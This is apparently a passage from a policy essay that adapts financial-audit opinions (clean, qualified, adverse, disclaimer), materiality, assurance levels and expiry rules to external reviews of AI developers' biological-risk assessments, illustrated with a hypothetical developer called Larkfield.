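Auditors divide a company's accounts into smaller claims, which they call assertions. A company that reports $150 million of inventory, for example, claims that the goods exist, that it owns them and that they are worth that much. The auditor needs a different test for each claim, because counting boxes shows that the goods exist but not what they are worth. A reviewer could divide up Larkfield's conclusion in the same way.

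| Question | In a financial audit | For Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Is the list of threat models complete? | Has the company recorded all its debts? | Write a separate list before reading Larkfield's, then compare the two |
| Are the steps realistic? | Are the assumptions behind an estimate reasonable? | Ask outside biologists which steps a real attacker could skip or learn |
| Does the evidence support the estimate? | Is the inventory worth what the company claims? | Rerun part of the experiment and look for others that Larkfield left out |
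| Is the public summary fair? | Do the notes give readers the information they need? | Compare the summary with the full assessment |

Developers can have reasons for leaving out a threat model. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threat models in its August 2026 risk report, though he understood the argument that they were not catastrophic enough on their own. A reviewer who accepts such an argument should still name the exclusion in the opinion, because readers may otherwise assume the assessment covers everything.

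Whether the steps are realistic often depends on how hard they are to learn. Developers may reason that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn in a laboratory and cannot easily get from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. This gives the reviewer good reason to ask Larkfield for evidence that novices couldn't do the same in biology, although a single case from chemistry doesn't prove that they could.

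Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. A reviewer can check for this by asking how much each limitation the developer admits changed the final rating. If Larkfield admits ten weaknesses in its evidence but would have given the same rating without them, it has probably not taken them into account.

Reviewers can already compare the public summary with a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The standard covers what each test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each developer included some useful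 details that the other two left out.

### Four opinions on one assessment

If the reviewer answers yes to all four questions, the opinion might read:

> In our opinion, Larkfield's assessment fairly presents, in all material respects, how much its model helps novices towards a biological weapon, and the evidence supports the conclusion that the risk is low. This opinion covers the model's public and research versions as they were on 1 March 2027. Its assurance level is AAL-2, and it expires on 1 September 2027.

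With 400 people in each group, the usual margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true increase is unlikely to be more than seven points, which is below Larkfield's limit of ten. With only 60 people in each group, the margin would be about 13 points. The same measured increase could then reflect a true increase of 15 points, and the reviewer could not give a clean opinion.

Now suppose that Larkfield tested only the public version. A novice who stole a laboratory's password could use the research version, and nobody knows how much it would help. The opinion becomes qualified:

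> Larkfield did not test whether a novice with a stolen password could get dangerous help from the research version, which 40 laboratories use. In our opinion, except for any changes we might have found necessary if it had, the assessment fairly presents how much the model helps novices, and the evidence supports the conclusion that the risk is low.

A qualified opinion is riskier in an AI risk assessment than in a financial audit. When an auditor could not check a $20 million investment, the worst possible error was $20 million. In an AI risk assessment, a single untested route could account for most of the risk, because an attacker needs only one. An "except for" opinion on Larkfield makes sense only if the reviewer has other evidence that the danger is limited, such as records showing that the laboratories control their passwords well. If thousands of people could use the research version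 and Larkfield did not know what they did with it, the reviewer should disclaim an opinion.

Larkfield could also limit its conclusion to the public version and ask for a clean opinion on that. This would be honest if readers could see that it had narrowed its claim. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditor excluded and why, including any denial of access. Such a list would make it harder for a developer to get a better grade by quietly making a smaller claim.

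For an adverse opinion, the reviewer needs evidence that the conclusion is wrong. Suppose the reviewer searches Larkfield's logs and finds another experiment, in which the volunteers first spent a day learning to use the model well:

> In our opinion, Larkfield's assessment does not fairly present how much its model helps novices work towards a biological weapon. In an experiment that Larkfield left out of the assessment, 45% of volunteers who used the public version succeeded, compared with 15% of those without it. This increase is three times the limit in Larkfield's framework and contradicts the conclusion that the risk is low.

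Before giving this opinion, the reviewer would have to rule out innocent explanations. For example, Larkfield might have dropped the experiment because someone had leaked the answers to the volunteers, though it should still have mentioned the experiment.

Finally, suppose Larkfield will not release the logs at all:

> We do not express an opinion on Larkfield's assessment. Larkfield refused to give us the logs of its experiments, citing trade secrets. The results of those experiments are the main evidence for its conclusion, and we had no other way to check them. We therefore could not obtain enough evidence to judge whether the conclusion is right.

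### Compliance, reasoning or safety

These sample opinions address whether Larkfield's evidence supports its conclusion. A reviewer could instead give an opinion on whether Larkfield did what it promised in its framework, or on whether the risk is acceptable.

The three verdicts can differ. Suppose Larkfield ran the one experiment it had promised, with 20 volunteers. It would deserve a clean opinion on compliance, but its reasoning would fail because 20 people are far too few to show that the model gives little help. The model might still be safe, perhaps because it can answer hardly any biology questions. METR made a similar distinction in May 2026, when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but found the evidence in the report inadequate.

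An opinion on reasoning also requires different work from an opinion on safety. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, separates confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outside reviewers examine how the developer ran its tests and whether the tests support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they apply independent methods. Confirmatory work may be enough for an opinion on reasoning if the developer's tests are good. An opinion on safety would normally also need independent tests and a limit on acceptable risk set by someone other than the developer.

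The main grade should be for reasoning, with a separate grade for compliance. Compliance alone is too easy to achieve when a company writes its own promises. An opinion on safety requires deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product, and a private reviewer has no special authority to do that. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set a maximum risk in certain areas and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. If a government did so, reviewers could begin to give opinions on safety.

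Most readers want to know whether the model is safe, and will treat a clean opinion on anything else as if it answered that question. Reviewers would make this problem worse by grading safety against limits they had invented themselves.

Reviewers still need criteria for good reasoning, and some exist already. STREAM covers how to report tests. In its guidance, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks evaluators who make claims about real-world effects to state their justifications and uncertainties explicitly, and to report enough for others to replicate the results. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI audits. Until such criteria exist, reviewers should list the ones they used in each opinion and point out any that the developer has recently loosened. For example, they should tell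 readers if Larkfield raised its limit for "little help" from ten points to 20 just before the review.

An important criterion is whether the assessment covers absolute risk, meaning all the danger from the developer's model, marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to a world where other companies' models already exist, or both. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for covering both. If Larkfield reported only marginal risk, it could call the risk low because a rival's model gives novices the same help. The rival could make the same argument about Larkfield's model, and both companies could receive clean opinions on equally dangerous models.

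### What is material when harm is rare and extreme?

A reviewer cannot set a dollar threshold for errors in Larkfield's assessment, but can still ask, as auditors do, whether an error could change a reader's decision.

For an AI risk assessment, the relevant decisions are mostly whether to release a model, who may use it and which safeguards it needs. If Larkfield wrote that it had 800 volunteers when it had 798, nobody would decide anything differently. If it reported an increase of two points when the true result was 12, the error would be material because it would hide a breach of the limit. The error would probably also be material if the true result was nine, since the margin of error would extend well past ten.

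Reviewers should be careful with very small probabilities. Suppose Larkfield estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its model contributes to an attack that kills a million people. That is an average of ten deaths a year. The reviewer then finds a threat model that Larkfield missed, which raises the chance to 1 in 10,000. The probability has risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the expected number of deaths has risen from ten to 100 a year. Experience would not reveal the error, because even at the higher figure the chance of an attack in ten years is only about 0.1%.

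Small errors can also multiply. Larkfield might estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that an attacker gets past the filters, the chance that its staff then fail to notice, and the chance that the attacker succeeds in the laboratory. If each estimate is half the true figure, the result is one-eighth of the true risk. A reviewer who judged the three errors separately might consider each tolerable.

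Nobody can really tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, so a numerical threshold would give a false impression of precision. A reviewer could instead treat an error as material if it:

- leaves out a credible way for the model to contribute to mass deaths;
- overstates a safeguard on which the conclusion depends;
- could move the risk rating to a higher level, alone or together with other errors.

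Developers would object that by this standard almost any mistake about biological weapons is material, so nobody would get a clean opinion. The standard therefore depends heavily on what counts as "credible". A reviewer who calls a threat model credible should be able to explain who might carry it out and why the known obstacles would not stop them. Even so, reviewers using this standard would give qualified opinions more often than company auditors do, which seems right while the methods for assessing AI risks are so new.

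### Can a reviewer give a clean opinion about an uncertain future?

Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor can give a clean opinion on accounts that contain a well-supported estimate, such as the cost of a product recall. But the auditor can usually compare that estimate with earlier recalls, and Larkfield has no similar record of biological attacks by novices using AI.

The rule on interacting uncertainties in IRBA's copy of ISA 705 may be a better guide. It requires a disclaimer when the auditor cannot judge the combined effect of several uncertainties. That situation is extremely rare in company accounts but may be normal in forecasts about AI. The danger from Larkfield's next model will depend on how much it knows, how well the filters work, which other tools people can combine it with and how quickly novices learn to use them. Someone might understand each of these factors fairly well today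 and still have little idea how dangerous the combination will be in two years.

Reviewers can deal with this by keeping opinions about present models separate from forecasts. One of Anthropic's risk reports has a chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons, with separate headings for the models it features, for other models and for "looking forward". A reviewer could give a clean opinion on the featured models and no opinion on the "looking forward" section.

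Minor updates are a harder case, because Larkfield may change its model every few weeks. Anthropic claimed that the assessment in its first sabotage report, which METR (2025) reviewed, also applied to future models within a specified scope. A clean opinion could likewise cover later versions if the limits were narrow and someone could check them. For example, Larkfield might promise that an updated model would have the same filters and score no higher on a fixed set of biology tests.

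Developers can also make claims that already allow for uncertainty. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it described as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. A reviewer might be unable to confirm that such a model posed a low risk, but could confirm that the developer had good reason to be unsure and had put the promised protections in place. The reviewer could therefore give a clean opinion on an assessment that admits deep uncertainty, but not on one that makes a confident claim the evidence cannot support.

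### Should a refusal count against the developer?

Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor assume that any evidence withheld without justification is unfavourable. Under the standards they cite, AS 3105 and ISA 705, a refusal to provide evidence usually leads to a disclaimer of opinion instead.

Their proposal sensibly aims to remove the incentive to hide bad results. If Larkfield knows that its logs would earn it an adverse opinion, and that hiding them would earn it a less embarrassing disclaimer, it will hide them. Developers with good results have good reason to show them, so a reader would be right to be suspicious of one that refuses.

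However, a reviewer who suspects a problem but has not seen the logs cannot honestly give an adverse opinion, because that would mean stating that the evidence contradicts the conclusion. The logs might be harmless, and Larkfield might be withholding them to protect a training method. If reviewers also used adverse opinions to punish secrecy, readers could not tell whether such an opinion meant that someone had found a danger.

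The better solution is to give a disclaimer that has serious consequences for the company. The SEC rejects accounts with either a disclaimer or an adverse opinion, so a listed company gains nothing by hiding its records. A regulator deciding whether Larkfield may release its model could likewise treat an unjustified refusal to share logs as no better than an adverse opinion. The reviewer would describe the refusal and give no weight to any claim that depends on the missing logs, without claiming to know what they contain.

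A reviewer who finds a gap in the records should ask again and set a deadline before treating it as a refusal, because the company may still supply what is missing. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

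A developer can also restrict a review before it begins. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can see only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Under international standards, an auditor normally may not accept an audit if the client's restrictions would clearly lead to a disclaimer. A reviewer may reasonably accept a narrow task on restricted terms, but should not then grade the developer's whole risk assessment.

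### The assurance level belongs beside the grade

A grade does not show how thoroughly the reviewer looked. A long review with access to Larkfield's logs would probably uncover its hidden experiment, but a reviewer with three weeks and a few documents might miss it. If a thorough review and a quick one were both graded "clean", readers could not tell them apart by the grade.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its AI Assurance Level. They point out that an auditor could also have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level is not a compliment. The wording should change with the level too. At AAL-1, a suitable opinion on Larkfield would be weaker than the earlier sample:

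> During three weeks of tests and document review, we found nothing to suggest that Larkfield's conclusion is wrong. We relied on Larkfield's own list of its experiments and did not check whether it was complete. Our assurance level is AAL-1.

Even full access does not guarantee high assurance. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones reports. Reviewers should state a lower level of assurance when they could not properly examine what they received.

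Developers will want to advertise a good grade and leave out a low level. The review contract should forbid quoting the grade without the level, so Larkfield could call its assessment "clean at AAL-1" but never just "clean".

### Expiry and withdrawal

Company accounts describe a year that has ended, but Larkfield's assessment describes a model that people are still using and Larkfield is still changing. An opinion on the assessment will therefore not stay accurate for long. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certification to specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change.

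Some reviewers already date their assessments. METR limited its first Frontier Risk Report to an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Developers' own ratings can change within months. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low in February 2026 to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

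Six months would be a reasonable limit for the opinion on Larkfield. It should lapse earlier if Larkfield:

- releases a more capable version, or gives the model new tools;
- loosens the filters or lets a new group of people use the research version;
- learns of a reliable way past the filters and cannot quickly block it;
- has a serious incident of a kind that its threat models do not cover.

The reviewer should withdraw an opinion on learning that it was wrong from the start. The Next Web reports that Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but that until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people rate a model's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. If a reviewer had confirmed in summer 2025 that the filters covered every user, that opinion would have been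 false on the day it came out. Readers may already have relied on an opinion, so they need to know whether it has expired or was wrong from the start.

A reviewer cannot withdraw an opinion over an event it has not heard about, so Larkfield should have to report these events within a few days. Updates are frequent, so if every small one suspended the opinion, Larkfield would almost never have a valid one. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review, and they warn auditors against overreacting. The reviewer and Larkfield should therefore agree on thresholds in advance, and an oversight body could show the current status of each opinion on a public website.

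### Should the public see the grades?

Public grades would let customers, insurers and politicians compare developers without reading hundreds of pages. A developer with an adverse opinion would have to explain itself, and a reviewer that gave a clean opinion to a dangerous model would risk its reputation.

There are also good arguments for keeping grades private. Many people would take a clean opinion as proof that a model was safe. Criminals would learn from Larkfield's qualified opinion that nobody had tested the research version. Public grades may also make reviewers more lenient, because a bad grade does more damage when it is public and the developer will fight harder to avoid it. METR and Redwood told Reuters that when they drafted, edited and redacted their report on OpenAI, they were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.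 They stood by its findings.

Bank supervision is the main example of the private approach. US examiners rate each bank from 1 (the strongest) to 5, and the bank may not publish its rating. Examiners can therefore be blunt without causing worried customers to withdraw their money. But the public may not learn about a bank's problems until after it fails. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, and the public learned about them from the Federal Reserve's later review.

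Confidential grades suit banks better than AI developers. The strongest reason to keep a bank's grade secret is that a bad one could cause a bank run, and a bad review of an AI model carries no such risk. Bank supervisors can also order a poorly rated bank to make changes, or can restrict its growth, while most AI reviewers have no power except publicity. If these reviewers had to keep their grades confidential, developers could easily ignore them.

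Secrecy can make companies uneasy too. The Trump administration told a few technology firms at a meeting that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of AI models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Others in the industry worried that firms outside the meeting would know too little to take part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "de facto licensing regime". He was objecting to secret rules, which are worse than secret grades because companies cannot prepare for them.

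The grade, assurance level, expiry date and main reasons should be public, while the dangerous details stay private. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, argues that when a reviewer has to leave something out, the public record should still include the conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and the existence of any material disagreement. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

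For its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies and one report for the public. The companies could decide which pieces of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

The reviewer should briefly delay publishing a qualified opinion over Larkfield's untested research version. It could tell Larkfield and the regulator at once and publish the opinion 30 days later, much as security researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw before they announce it. If Larkfield ran the missing test in that time and the results were reassuring, the final opinion would be clean. The reviewer should then publish the original grade as well, so readers can see what the review changed.

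Different names for the grades might reduce the false comfort, because "clean" sounds like it describes the model. "Supported", "supported except for", "contradicted" and "no opinion" would make it clearer that the reviewer is grading Larkfield's argument.

### What should follow an adverse verdict

Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. The consequence should depend on whether the model is already in use.

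If Larkfield has not yet released the model, an adverse opinion should stop the release until Larkfield corrects its assessment and a reviewer accepts the correction. Larkfield should be able to appeal quickly, and a second reviewer could repeat the disputed part of the work. A mistaken delay would cost Larkfield a few weeks of sales, whereas nobody could undo a biological attack. The same hold should apply after a disclaimer that results from an unjustified refusal.

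A released model is a harder case, because hospitals and businesses may depend on it. A government regulator should decide what to do, since the reviewer knows about the risk but has no mandate to weigh it against the disruption to users. The regulator could order tighter filters, suspend the research version or, in the worst case, withdraw the model. Larkfield should also have to publish a response to each of the reviewer's findings within a month. At least one developer agrees with the general idea. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) accepted that developers should keep disclosing risks and incidents and be accountable to government.

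If an adverse opinion can delay a product worth billions of dollars, Larkfield will put great pressure on the reviewer to give a qualified opinion instead. An overseer should therefore check qualified opinions especially closely.

Larkfield could also publish the missing experiment, change its rating from low to high and receive a clean opinion without making the model any safer. The regulator would therefore have to consider the rating as well as the opinion, and keep the hold in place until Larkfield had reduced the risk.
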